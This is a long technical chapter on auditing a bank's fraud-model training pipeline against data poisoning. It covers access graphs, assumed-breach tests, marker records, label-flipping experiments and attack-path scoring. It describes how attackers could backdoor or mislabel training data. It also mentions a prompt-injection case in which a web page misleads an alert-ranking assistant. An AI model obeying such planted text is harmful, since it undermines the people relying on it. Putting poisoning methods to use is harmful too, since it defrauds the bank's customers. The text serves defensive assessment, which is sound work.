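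Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives anyone with the link certain permissions for a set time. Wiz, the cloud-security company that found the problem, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token covered the entire storage account instead of just the models. The link therefore exposed another 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

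The token also allowed full control, though the link's creators presumably thought of it as a download link. Anyone with the link could have deleted files, or attacked other people's computers by replacing the models, which were pickle files like those in Hawkins's attacks, with malicious ones.

The link stayed public for almost three years. The researchers posted the first token in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, they extended the expiry date to 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

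Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure but said that it revealed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Its scanner had found the link earlier, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. Neither company reports that anyone else used the link or changed a model. Reviewing the storage settings would not have helped much, because the account still looked private. Azure kept no record of such tokens, which the user's browser created.

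### When a low rating is right

Assessors have understandable reasons to give read access a low rating. It changes no data and stops no service, so of the three security goals it affects only confidentiality. Any further harm comes later and elsewhere, as a fraud that nobody connects with the analyst's account. Bitton and colleagues note that common risk-assessment tools describe a computer by its software, services, file permissions and network connections but leave out what its applications do, so they treat a training set like any other file.

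The low rating is sometimes correct. If a model learns only from public data, an attacker learns little by reading the pipeline's copy. If a model forecasts how much cash each branch will need, perhaps nobody would profit from fooling it. The rating is also fair where read access shows only monthly totals. The bank's curated store meets none of these conditions, because it holds private, labelled records for a model that criminals have strong reason to evade. As far as anyone has shown, the breach at Mercor also involved only copying, yet the company lost a major customer as a result.

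Before accepting a low rating for read access, an assessor should at least search the readable files for credentials. A single working key can give someone with read access the ability to write as well, in which case the low rating is wrong.

### Logs, masking and a separate validation store

Access logs can show which data a thief copied. Wiz notes that Azure customers must switch on the relevant logging separately for each storage account, and that the cost rises with the number of requests. Logs are more useful with an alert on volume, because copying a million rows at once stands out if the analyst normally reads 20,000 a day. However, a patient thief could take the same million in 50 days at the normal rate, and might need far fewer to train a substitute model.

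Masking replaces identifying details, as the preparation job does with card numbers. It makes a privacy breach less serious and prevents the thief from looking up the history of one stolen card, but it doesn't fully protect even privacy. Someone who saw a colleague pay 48 euros for a train ticket at 09:14 could find that row. If every row for a card carries the same code, they could also find the colleague's other payments.

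Masking also does little to stop an attacker from training a substitute model, because it deliberately preserves the patterns that make the data useful for training. The bank has to withhold the labels or the individual rows to prevent this. The analyst, who compiles reports, could probably manage with daily totals for each merchant, but somebody would have to prepare a new total whenever a report changes.

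The bank could also move its test rows out of the curated store into a validation store with its own short list of readers. A separate evaluation job would read the rows and return only overall scores. Someone planning a backdoor from the analyst's account could then no longer check whether the trigger occurs in the test rows. The data scientist still needs to study individual errors to improve the model, so the bank can keep an ordinary test set for that work and use the closed one only to decide whether a new model goes live.

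## How to assess the pipeline step by step

To find out whether someone could poison the bank's fraud model, an assessor has to work out who can change the training data, try the routes that look open, and see whether anyone notices. The procedure has eight steps, and their order matters because testers can't choose useful starting accounts until they know which accounts lead to the curated store.

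| Step | Input | Method | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree scope and safety rules | System owners, contracts, training schedule | Write down the targets, the limits and who can stop the test | Signed agreement with contacts | A store has no owner who can give permission |
| 2. List data stores and identities | Cloud bills, account lists, access logs | Compile two lists separately and compare them | Inventory with an owner for every entry | An identity in the logs is not in the inventory |
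| 3. Draw data flows and trust boundaries | Inventory, job code, schedules | Trace sample rows from source to training | Diagram naming the identity behind each transfer | Nobody can explain where a row came from |
| 4. Review accounts and roles | Role settings, age of credentials, staff lists | Compare access with the task and with recent use | List of unneeded permissions and old credentials | A former contractor's token still works |
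| 5. Compute effective writers and readers | Roles, limits, denials, code and machine settings | Search backwards from each store | The route for every identity found | An identity can write where nobody intended |
| 6. Run assumed-breach tests | Ordinary accounts, a copy of the pipeline | Try the predicted routes, look for others, insert marker records | Timed log of every identity gained | An account gets further than its task requires |
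| 7. Test detection and revocation | Routes that worked, list of staff on call | Repeat a route unannounced, then disable the account | Times of alert, response and loss of access | Training starts before anyone reacts |
| 8. Retest repairs | Findings and the changes made | Repeat the tests, recompute the routes, run the normal jobs | Results before and after | The same store is open by another route |

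### Scope and safety rules

The assessment should cover the systems that affect the data, regardless of which department or company runs them. At the bank, this includes the code repository and the labelling firm's tool, since both affect the curated store. If another company runs either system, the bank also needs that company's written permission to assess it.

Testers should change things only in a copy of the pipeline. The copy needs the same code, roles and checks as the original, but with synthetic payments and accounts that cannot access the live stores. In its risk assessment for AI systems, Microsoft also recommends a test environment that closely resembles production. Testers can export the role settings of both versions and compare them line by line, because a route closed in the copy may be open in the original.

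Some weaknesses, such as a key left in an old notebook, exist only in the live pipeline. Testers can search for these without changing anything. If they find a key, they should record its location and last four characters instead of the whole key. The safety rules should specify in advance whether testers may try the key, name someone who can stop the test at any hour, and limit who knows about the detection test.

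Microsoft advises organisations without a working security programme to set one up before they start on AI. A company that can't list its employees' accounts would gain little from testing its training pipeline.

### Stores, identities and flows

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires an inventory of AI assets and their connections. The inventory should include backups, caches, test sets and extracts in notebooks as well as the main data stores, since a false record can survive in any of them.

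Two separately compiled lists give a rough idea of what is missing from both. Suppose the bank's data team lists 24 stores, the cloud bills show 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 34 stores. If the two lists were independent, the estimated total would be:

24 × 30 / 20 = 36

About two stores would therefore be on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a forgotten store with almost no running costs is easy to leave off both.

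Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide AI assets into eight types, which make a useful checklist: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, and the settings that control training. Validation criteria are easy to forget, but someone who can lower the test score the bank requires of a new model can get a bad model approved without changing the data.

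The assessor then draws an arrow for each transfer of data and labels the arrow with the identity that makes the transfer. A trust boundary is a place where data pass from one party's control to another's, or from an identity with few permissions to one with more. The bank has trust boundaries where it imports merchants' web pages, where the labeller's answers arrive, and where the preparation job fetches its script. At each boundary, the assessor notes who authenticates, what the receiving program checks, and what happens to data that fail the check.

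Diagrams tend to show how the designers meant the pipeline to work. The assessor can test the bank's diagram by picking twenty curated rows at random and asking the team to trace each one to its source. Microsoft recommends that an organisation be able to trace every model to its training data, keep a full copy of that data, and withdraw any model trained on data it did not track.

### Accounts, roles and reach

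A setting can look right and still not protect anything. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) repeats an older checklist of four questions about any security control, which are whether it is present, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves the policy's aim, and whether people follow it. The bank's rule that a colleague must approve changes to the preparation script is switched on and blocks ordinary users, but it fails the third question because the data scientist can bypass it as administrator. It may also fail the fourth if the reviewer approves 300-line changes within ten seconds.

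Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training normally needs only read access to datasets, so a training job with write permission on the curated store is a finding. The same applies to a program that only validates data. Unused permissions are harder to judge. A permission that nobody has used for 90 days may be left over from an old project, or the preparation job may need it at the end of the year.

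The assessor then finds the effective writers and readers of each store by following the graph of identities backwards. If an identity can read a stored key, the graph needs an arrow from that identity to the one the key belongs to. Otherwise, the search would miss a reader who can use the key to become a writer.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

The assessor also has to work out which attacks these permissions would allow. The usual method is to take an attack from a catalogue such as MITRE's and check, for each step, whether a weakness in the system would permit it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose asset-centric threat modelling instead. The assessor records which asset each weakness affects and how much control it gives an attacker, then compares these records with a list of the minimum control each attack needs.

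They distinguish four degrees of write access. An attacker may be able to change an asset freely, change it within limits, influence it indirectly through another asset, or contribute data to it without being able to read the rest. The bank's analyst can change curated data freely through the shell. The labeller can change it only within limits, because the label is just one field. A customer can contribute payments and, through the app, answers about them.

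In their analysis, a backdoor attacker must at least be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the finished model's inputs. The bank's customers can do both, so the method lists a customer-planted backdoor as a possible attack. A review of the pipeline's roles would miss this attack because customers have no role in the pipeline.

Asset-centric modelling saves work when new attacks appear. Suppose the bank's pipeline has seven parts and the catalogue has 40 attacks. Checking every attack against every part takes up to 280 examinations, and each new attack requires up to seven more. With the asset-centric method, the assessor examines the seven parts once and compares the results with the requirements of each of the 40 attacks. A new attack requires only one more comparison, which a program can do.

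However, the categories are coarse. "Contribute" covers both a customer who can add one payment and a supplier who can add 100,000, although perhaps only the supplier can add enough for a backdoor. The assessor should therefore also record how many records an identity can add and whether it controls their labels. To avoid overlooking threats, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also assume that anyone who can freely change an asset can read it, but some data stores accept new records from accounts that cannot read the old ones.

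An attack catalogue is more useful for planning a test, because it describes the attacker's steps in order. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They demonstrate their method on one system, an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents, and one system is too little evidence to show that the method finds more threats. It would make sense for the bank to use the asset-centric method to decide what to test and the catalogue to write the test plan.

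### Assumed-breach tests

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with an ordinary account and see how far they can get with it. This saves the days they might have spent phishing for a password, which would have shown only that one employee could be deceived.

At the bank, the testers should start from at least the labeller's, the analyst's and the data scientist's accounts. They should also run one test from inside the preparation job, with only the job's permissions, as if a malicious file had taken it over. The attack on Hugging Face began from a similar position.

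One tester tries the routes that the graph predicts. Another works without seeing the graph, because someone who has seen it tends to try only the routes it shows. If a predicted route doesn't work, the graph may leave out a safeguard, or the tester may have made a mistake. If an unpredicted route works, the graph is missing an arrow, and the assessor should look for similar missing arrows elsewhere.

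The testers should stop as soon as they have harmless proof that a route works. For example, after opening the shell on the preparation job's machine, the analyst's tester can check which identity the shell is using, which changes no data. The log should record the time, the starting account, every identity gained and the permission that allowed each step, so that someone else can repeat the test.

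A test that finds no way in is weak evidence of safety, because two people working for a week can try only a small share of the possible routes of attack.

### Marker records

Testers may be able to write to a store without their changes reaching the model, since a later check could remove them. To see what happens to such a change, testers can add a marker record, which is harmless and easy to recognise. None of the official documents compared below describes this test. Practical DevSecOps, a security-training company, describes the closest one, in which a tester looks for known strings in a model's output as proof that training data have leaked. That test detects data leaking from a model, not whether a record has entered its training data.

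The test has six parts:

1. Run the copied pipeline once without markers to confirm that it works.
2. Design a valid record that the testers can still recognise after the preparation job has transformed it.
3. Insert the record under one chosen identity, and use a different marker for every identity and route.
4. Let the jobs run on their normal schedule, then search for the marker in every store and in the rows that training actually read.
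5. List the checks that should have noticed it, and note which ones rejected it, which raised an alert and which did nothing.
6. Ask the data team to remove the record from every copy without telling them where the copies are, then search again.

For the bank, a marker could be a payment of 7,313.13 euros at 04:44 to an invented merchant, with a reserved reference number. A special card number would not survive, because the preparation job replaces card numbers. The testers first check that no existing row has the same amount and time. The payment's label should be correct, and nobody should put the resulting model into use.

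One marker per route may not be enough. If the bank's training job randomly sets aside 20 per cent of the rows for testing, a single marker has a one-in-five chance of being among them, and the testers might wrongly conclude that something had blocked it. With five markers per route, the chance that all five are set aside is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

The testers also need a control, which is a marker inserted by a route that they know is open. If they can't find the control in the training rows, their search doesn't work. These invented results show what the bank might learn:

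| Identity and route | Inserted into | Reached training | What noticed it | Copies left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation job (control) | Curated store | Yes | Nothing, as expected | 0 |
| Analyst, directly | Curated store | No | The store refused the write | None made |
| Analyst, through the shell | Curated store | Yes | Nothing | 2 |
| Data engineer | Raw events | Yes | An alert that nobody opened | 1 |
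| Import from a web page | Raw events | No | The merchant check | 1 |

The analyst's two rows show why testers should try indirect routes as well as direct ones. In the data engineer's case, the bank has a working alert but needs someone to read it.

Suppose the two remaining copies of the analyst's marker are in a weekly backup and in an extract on the data scientist's computer. The backup is the more serious problem, because restoring it after an attack would bring back the false record. The bank also can't simply delete a record from a trained model's parameters, so it has to find and withdraw every model trained on that record, then train replacements on clean data.

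A marker may fail to reach training for reasons unrelated to security, such as when the job discards the record because of a formatting mistake or postpones it until the next night. Even when a check rejects the marker for a good reason, the result applies only to that record on that route. An attacker who knows the check can design other records to pass it.

Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. If 30 independent markers all fail to get through, the true success rate for such records could still be about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence:

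1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At that rate, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned records would have to insert about 2,600. That is an obstacle for the labeller but hardly one for someone who can run a script as the data engineer. A negative result also does not show whether someone has already altered the data.

### Detection, revocation and repairs

To test detection, the testers repeat a successful route without warning the on-call staff. They record when the action appears in a log, when an alert goes out, when a person responds, and when the account loses access.

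The action may not appear in any log, because detailed logging is often off by default, as Microsoft confirms for Azure Machine Learning. The testers should start with an ordinary read of one known file and check that they can find that read in the log.

After an engineer disables the account, the testers try every token and session again to find out how long access lasts. Suppose an alert goes out four minutes after the test begins, an engineer disables the account 40 minutes later, and a token issued earlier works for another 45 minutes. The testers have had access for 89 minutes, including 45 minutes after the bank thought it had ended.

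A script can insert 250 records in seconds, so even a much faster response might not prevent the writes. The bank can still prevent harm by stopping the next training run. If a false row arrives at half past midnight, the bank has two and a half hours to do this. The test should therefore check whether the person on call knows how to postpone training and has permission to do it.

An automatic check can stop a training run without waiting for anyone to step in. *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency's edition of the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends verifying the data store's certificate before each training run and aborting the run if the check fails. To test this in the copy, the testers alter one row without signing the change and then start training. If training goes ahead, the check doesn't work. They should then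 alter a row using the preparation job's identity, which can sign its own changes. That change will probably pass, showing the bank that signatures can't detect tampering by a job that is allowed to sign.

The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while gradual changes point to natural changes in the data. This is a poor way to detect backdoors, which barely affect performance on ordinary inputs.

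Decoys, such as fake data stores or fake passwords, give a clearer signal. *General controls*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, recommends them. The testers can open a decoy and time the response.

The bank must also be able to restore its data to a known good state, as ETSI recommends. A convincing test is to rebuild last Tuesday's curated store in the copy and compare its hash with the one recorded at the time. Detailed official advice on responding to AI incidents is still being prepared. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide and is considering changes to its guide on logs.

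After each repair, the testers repeat the original attack from the same account. They also recompute the whole graph, because the repair may have left another route open, such as the data scientist's route through the code-deployment account. Finally, the normal jobs have to run under the new permissions, preferably through a month-end. If a repair breaks the nightly run, somebody will probably restore the old role, perhaps without telling the assessor.

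### What official and industry guidance asks for

Most official guidance on AI data tells organisations which protections to have but not how to test them. OWASP's guide is the exception among the five compared here. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates the guide's first full version to November 2025 and describes tests for the application, the model, the data and the infrastructure.

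| Publisher | Status in December 2026 | Main advice on data access | Tests or controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Available online, based on a 2013 security standard | Role-based access, separate accounts, regular audits, a hash check before use | Controls |
| NSA and partners | Version 1.0, from May 2025 | Access according to sensitivity, signed changes, a record of origins | Controls |
| NIST | Discussion draft, from January 2026 | Separate identities for pipelines, service accounts limited to named datasets | Controls, with penetration testing as a candidate |
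| ETSI | European standard, adopted in December 2025 | A review of access control, separate environments, least privilege | Controls, plus a duty to test |
| OWASP | Version 1.0, still an "incubator project" | Tests for exposed and leaking training data | Tests |

Microsoft gives the most detailed advice on accounts. It recommends regularly auditing accounts with access to a dataset to check that they should have that access and are behaving normally. Development and research accounts should have no access to production databases, and production accounts should have no access to development or research databases. Microsoft says its guidance is not prescriptive because the right measures depend on the platform and the type of data. The guidance builds on the 2013 edition of the ISO 27001 security standard, while ETSI refers to the 2022 edition, so a company that uses Microsoft's list should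 check it against the newer edition.

The NSA and its partners cover access control only briefly and give much more space to hashes, signatures and records of origin. They recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed. The bank could use such a ledger to find out which identity changed a row, but it would still need the graph to find out which other identities could have acted through that one.

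NIST planned to publish a draft for public comment by the end of June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST renamed the project that day, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST intends to finish the series in 2027. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

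ETSI's document is the firmest of the five. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It requires developers to test systems for security before releasing them ("shall") and recommends that they use independent testers ("should"). The standard does not prescribe a method but refers to a companion document on assessing conformity, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

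OWASP's guide is the most useful of the five for writing a test plan, although OWASP still classes it as an "incubator" project, meaning one at an early stage. According to Practical DevSecOps, the guide's three main kinds of data test cover exposure of training data, leaks while the system is running, and the diversity of the dataset. These tests examine what the data contain and what leaks out, so they do not replace checking who can actually write to the data.

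A bank could probably pass a paper review against the four lists of controls and still have five effective writers. A reviewer can confirm that roles exist, that audits take place and that someone has checked the hashes, all without working out what the roles allow when combined.

### Suppliers, managed services and later changes

A supplier may refuse to let the bank test its systems, often for the good reason that a test could expose other customers' data. The bank can ask for the results of an independent test instead. The NSA and its partners suggest requiring a formal certificate that the data contain nothing known to be compromised. The certificate has limited value because it covers only known problems, so a supplier that has never checked its data can honestly sign it.

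Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend writing down what an attacker could have done at the supplier and giving a reason for each assumed limit on the attacker. They accept records of origin, wide use and the producer's reputation as reasons. Reputation is the weakest of the three, as the experience of Mercor's customers shows.

Unless it has better evidence, the bank should assume that the supplier can change anything in its deliveries. The bank can then test its own import process by adding markers to a copy of a delivery and checking which ones get through. It should find out whether the process accepts everything before it renews the contract.

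Customers can partly test managed cloud services. Within the provider's rules for testing, a customer can start a job, check which identity it runs under and test what that identity can reach. Outside researchers used roughly this method to find that a read-only role on Google's platform led to full control of a machine. The customer can't inspect the provider's internal code or find out which of the provider's staff can reach the data, so it depends on audit reports and the contract for those. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud providers support the standard's security requirements.

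A review also goes out of date. Suppose the bank changes its roles 20 times a month, and one change in a hundred accidentally creates a new effective writer. The chance that the result is still correct is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, after three months and 9 per cent after a year. Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment once or twice a year, which would leave the bank relying on an outdated result much of the time. NIST's draft ties vulnerability scans to significant changes in the model or pipeline as well as to fixed intervals. ETSI (2026) considers occasional audits insufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a separate specification for automated, continuous assessment.

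The bank could recompute the graph every night before training and hold back the new model if an unexpected writer appears. This would cause little disruption, because the previous day's model can screen payments in the meantime. But the program will find only the kinds of route it was written to detect, so people still need to run assumed-breach tests at least once a year and after any major change to the pipeline.

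## Combining pipeline findings with tests of the model

The bank's assessment found five effective writers, so the bank knows who could change its curated data, but not yet what the fraud model would do after such a change. Testers can find out by simulating an attacker with the same access that the assessment found. If they assume too much access, the bank pays for defences against an attacker it doesn't face, and if they assume too little, the model could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a real attacker.

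### From a finding to an attacker

The testers need four facts about an identity: which records an attacker using it could change, how many, for how long, and what the attacker could learn about the model. The duration is easy to underestimate. A stolen password may work for only 30 days, but if the bank trains on the past year's payments, a false label affects every new model for up to a year.

| Pipeline finding | What the attacker can change | Knowledge to assume | Justified test |
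|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's account has only a password | Labels of disputed payments, up to the daily workload | Details of the disputed cases | Change labels and retrain |
| Analyst can open a shell on the preparation job's machine | Any part of any curated row | All features and labels | Plant a backdoor that a payer could trigger, and retrain |
| Import accepts a supplier's file unchecked | New records, up to a full delivery | The supplier's own records | Add false records and retrain |
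| Old token can delete raw events | Which payments the model learns from | Raw events | Remove one kind of fraud and retrain |
| Analyst can read curated data | Only their own payments | All features and labels | Train a substitute model and try to evade the real one |
| Training job's account can replace the model file | The whole model | Everything | No retraining; check that the file in use is the one the bank tested |

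The assessment should also set the number of attempts for an evasion test. Eight of the black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to the model, but only 4.8 per cent of the practitioners they surveyed allowed a number in that range. About 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, a similar share set no limit, and 36.5 per cent allowed no queries at all. A thief with five stolen cards would get few attempts, so a test that allowed 1,000 would exaggerate the danger to the bank.

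The testers should begin with an attacker who knows only what someone using the identity would know. They can then repeat the test with an attacker who knows everything about the model. If that attacker also fails with the same number of records, the bank has less reason to worry about one with less knowledge.

### Testing what the labeller could do

Suppose the labeller handles 400 disputed payments a day, the bank reviews labelling accounts every 30 days, and the model trains on 3 million records. A thief who takes over the account just after a review can alter:

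400 × 30 = 12,000 records, or 12,000 / 3,000,000 = 0.4 per cent

That share understates the problem. If 30,000 of the 3 million records are frauds, and half of the labeller's cases are real frauds, the thief can relabel 6,000 frauds as legitimate, which is a fifth of the fraud examples the model learns from.

A thief who falsified every label would probably be noticed before the month was out. One who falsified one label in twenty would change only 20 a day, or 600 between reviews. Three test sizes cover this range:

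| Changed labels | Share of training data | Time needed if every label is false | Time needed if one in twenty is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.008% | Less than a day | 13 days |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 2.5 days | 50 days |
| 12,000 | 0.4% | 30 days | 600 days |

The smallest number comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models.

The testers retrain the model in the isolated copy of the pipeline. They change only labels the account could have reached, which are those of disputed payments from one 30-day period. For the two smaller sizes, they relabel frauds at travel merchants as legitimate, as a thief planning to buy train tickets with stolen cards might do. They also run both sizes with randomly chosen labels. For the largest size, they reverse every label the account handled, which also marks 6,000 legitimate payments as fraud.

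The clean control is the same training run with no changed labels. Training involves chance, so the testers repeat each of the six set-ups with five random seeds, the starting values for the program's random choices. They use the same five seeds for every set-up so that they can compare each altered model with the clean model trained with the same seed. The 30 training runs take 20 hours of computing if each takes 40 minutes. Afterwards the testers delete the altered data and models.

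The testers run all the models on the same test payments, with labels that two other people have confirmed. They don't use the bank's usual test rows, since those could contain the thief's labels too. They measure each model's overall accuracy and the share of travel fraud it misses at the bank's normal decision threshold.

They need both measures because targeted changes to the data can leave overall accuracy the same. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a vehicle classifier whose training data contained 48 trucks falsely labelled as cars. These made up 0.5 per cent of all the labels and roughly a sixth of the truck labels, since about 3 per cent of the examples were trucks. The model then classified about 96 per cent of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. The paper points out that if a model fails completely on a class that makes up a share β of the data,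 its accuracy falls by at most β. This assumes that the model does as well as before on everything else and that the test data contain the same share of the class. Accuracy could therefore have fallen by up to 2.9 points. It didn't fall at all, so the clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for something other than cars.

If 200 of the bank's 400,000 test payments are travel frauds, a model that misses every one of them loses at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Chance also matters with only 200 frauds. If the clean models miss about 10 per cent of them, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points. The bank should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a real effect, such as a rise of at least 5 points in four of the five pairs of runs. Each possible outcome changes the priority of the repair:

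| Outcome | Priority of repairing the labeller's access |
|---|---|
| 250 changed labels have a real effect on missed travel fraud | Urgent. A thief needs less than a day, so a monthly review is no protection |
| 1,000 do, but 250 do not | High. A daily comparison of labellers' decisions could help until the bank has arranged second labels |
| Only 12,000 do, and overall accuracy falls noticeably | Medium. The bank's accuracy test would probably hold back the new model |
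| Only 12,000 do, and overall accuracy hardly changes | High. The accuracy test would not stop the model, so the bank also needs a limit on missed fraud in each subgroup |
| No size has a real effect | Lower for this account and this attack, unchanged for other routes |
| The clean models differ from one another as much as from the altered ones | Undecided. The testers need more seeds or more test frauds |

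### Scoring attack paths

The bank will have several such findings and can't repair everything at once. It can rank them by scoring each complete attack path. In 2021, Bitton and colleagues proposed a method that puts ordinary intrusions and attacks on models into the same graph.

They extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs from facts and rules. A fact might be that a web server has a known flaw, or that a model is trained on data stored on a particular machine. A rule states what an attacker can do when certain facts hold. Under one of their poisoning rules, the attacker must understand the model's task, have a similar dataset, be able to write to the training data and labels, and be able to send the model a few inputs. The company must also retrain the model continually. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly until it has found every path to the attacker's goal.

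The risk of a path is then the impact of the attack multiplied by the likelihood that the attacker completes it:

risk = I × LH

If a path needs several steps, the method multiplies their likelihoods. If either of two routes is enough, it combines their likelihoods as p + q − pq. For routes with likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.35, the combined likelihood is about 0.75, and closing the less likely route lowers it only to 0.61. The formula assumes the routes are independent, but at the bank one stolen account might open both.

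For an ordinary software flaw, the likelihood is 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on whether the flaw is easy, moderately difficult or difficult to exploit. An attack on a model gets one of the same three values, depending on how well the attack performs. Bitton and colleagues apply the method to an invented company. In the first attack path, the attacker evades the model by sending it inputs and watching its decisions. In the second, the attacker takes over a web server, exploits a flaw in the database and poisons the training data. The first two rows of the table are their results, and the last two are recalculations.

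| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.201 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.100 |
| Poisoning, with the equation as printed | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.203 |
| Poisoning, if the attacker already has write access | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.231 |

They conclude that the company should deal with evasion first. However, their printed equation gives the best-performing attacks the lowest likelihood, while their worked example gives them the highest. The example makes more sense, so the equation is probably a misprint. Anyone who programmed the method from the equation would get the opposite ranking, by a margin of 0.002.

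The last row matters more to the bank. Once an assumed-breach test has shown that the analyst's account can write curated data, the bank no longer has to guess how hard it is to reach the data from that account. It can also replace the remaining guess with the success rate from retraining. If a is the chance that an attacker gets the starting account and p is the chance that the poisoning then works, the risk is 0.66 × a × p. Poisoning ranks above the evasion path when a × p exceeds about 0.31.

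Bitton and colleagues give each type of attack a general severity score, based on eight experts' comparisons of pairs of attributes. Poisoning attacks scored between 5.6 and 6.8, compared with 7.9 for evasion that uses only the model's decisions and 8.0 for copying a model through queries. Poisoning scored lower because the attacker needs write access to the training data. An assessor who has found such access in a pipeline should therefore not use the general score to argue that poisoning is a minor risk.

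The experts agreed well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they could still be wrong. The only demonstration was the invented company with its two paths. Nobody carried out the attacks or compared the scores with real incidents. The figures can help rank findings, but they aren't measured probabilities.

Later work has extended the approach more than it has validated it. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) added rules for applications made of several AI agents, attacked a trip planner and an email responder, and showed that MulVAL could produce graphs of those attacks. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) used a language model to help build the graphs and obtained, for each of 54 web-security tasks, a graph that reached the attacker's goal, in a median time of about 25 seconds. Testing with such graphs has yet to be compared with unguided testing,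 so it is not known whether they help testers find more.

The best-tested scoring method is in *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025). It combines an attack's feasibility, its success rate in published research and its impact. *FRAME* applies the method to six real systems, whose developers generally agreed with the rankings. Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This support is limited because the developers and experts judged rankings they had already seen instead of making their own first, and again nobody carried out the attacks. A language model extracted the success rates from papers, 56 per cent of which concerned computer vision. In a manual check of 50 records, its average accuracy score was 0.8.

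A pipeline assessment could greatly change the results of this method. The feasibility score comes from a questionnaire that the system's owners fill in, and one factor is whether the attacker can manipulate the training data. The method multiplies the factors, so a zero for that one makes the risk of a poisoning attack zero. Before its assessment, the bank would have entered zero for the analyst in good faith.

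Breier and colleagues score confidentiality, integrity and availability by weighting many factors, including the quality of security controls. In a weighted total like this, good marks for logging and staff training could offset an open route to the curated store, though the individual marks would still show the problem.

### Judging a test by what the system does

A scoring method still needs a definition of a successful attack. In ordinary penetration testing, testers succeed when they gain access they shouldn't have, such as control of a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes a broader criterion, under which an AI system is penetrated when an attacker with realistic, stated capabilities makes it violate one of its operational objectives. An attacker may do this with stolen access or with inputs that the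 system accepts from anyone.

Their procedure has six steps. The testers define the objectives, identify the model behaviour each one depends on, and list the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour. They then decide what counts as failure, run the attack scenarios, and report the evidence, including how often each attack succeeded.

The bank needs an objective specific enough to test. "The model should be reliable" is too vague, but "the model misses no more than 15 per cent of fraud in any merchant category" might work. The bank has to set the limit before the test, since it could otherwise choose one that the model happens to meet.

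Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes, which suit the labeller test. If 1,000 changed labels push missed travel fraud above 15 per cent in most runs, the penetration is confirmed. If this happens only when labellers can choose their own cases, the penetration is conditional. If missed fraud rises from 10 to 14 per cent, the model is susceptible but still meets the objective. If the clean models also miss more than 15 per cent, the bank has a quality problem that no attacker caused. If the testers observe no penetration, that result applies only to the scenarios they tried.

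Repairs can also be sorted by the stage at which they act, which helps when the first choice is impractical. The bank could protect the labeller's login, have a second person check the labels, test each new model for missed fraud by category, or send large travel payments to an employee for review. The last two would still help after false labels had reached the training data.

The proposal has had even less validation than the scoring methods. Its only example is a hypothetical assistant that ranks security alerts. An attacker plants text on a web page, and the assistant treats it as an instruction and gives a serious alert a low rating. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ran no experiment with such an assistant, and they do not specify how many trials are enough or how to score the severity of a violation.

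The criterion is useful for the bank's model tests, but used alone it would give too little weight to some pipeline findings. A thief who copies a year of customers' payment records does not change how the model behaves. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat conventional compromise as a special case of their definition, but the definition covers data theft only if the bank lists confidentiality among its objectives. An intruder may also hold write access for months without using it. The bank should record both the theft and the unused access as findings, even though the model still meets its limit.

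### Closed access or a robust model

The bank's security team might object that this retraining is unnecessary, because attackers can't poison the model if they can't make unauthorised changes to the data. The team might add that closing a route stops every attack that depends on it, including those not yet invented, while a model test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Some companies can come close to this level of control. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 47.1 per cent of the practitioners whose training data were closed to outsiders also used no data from public sources.

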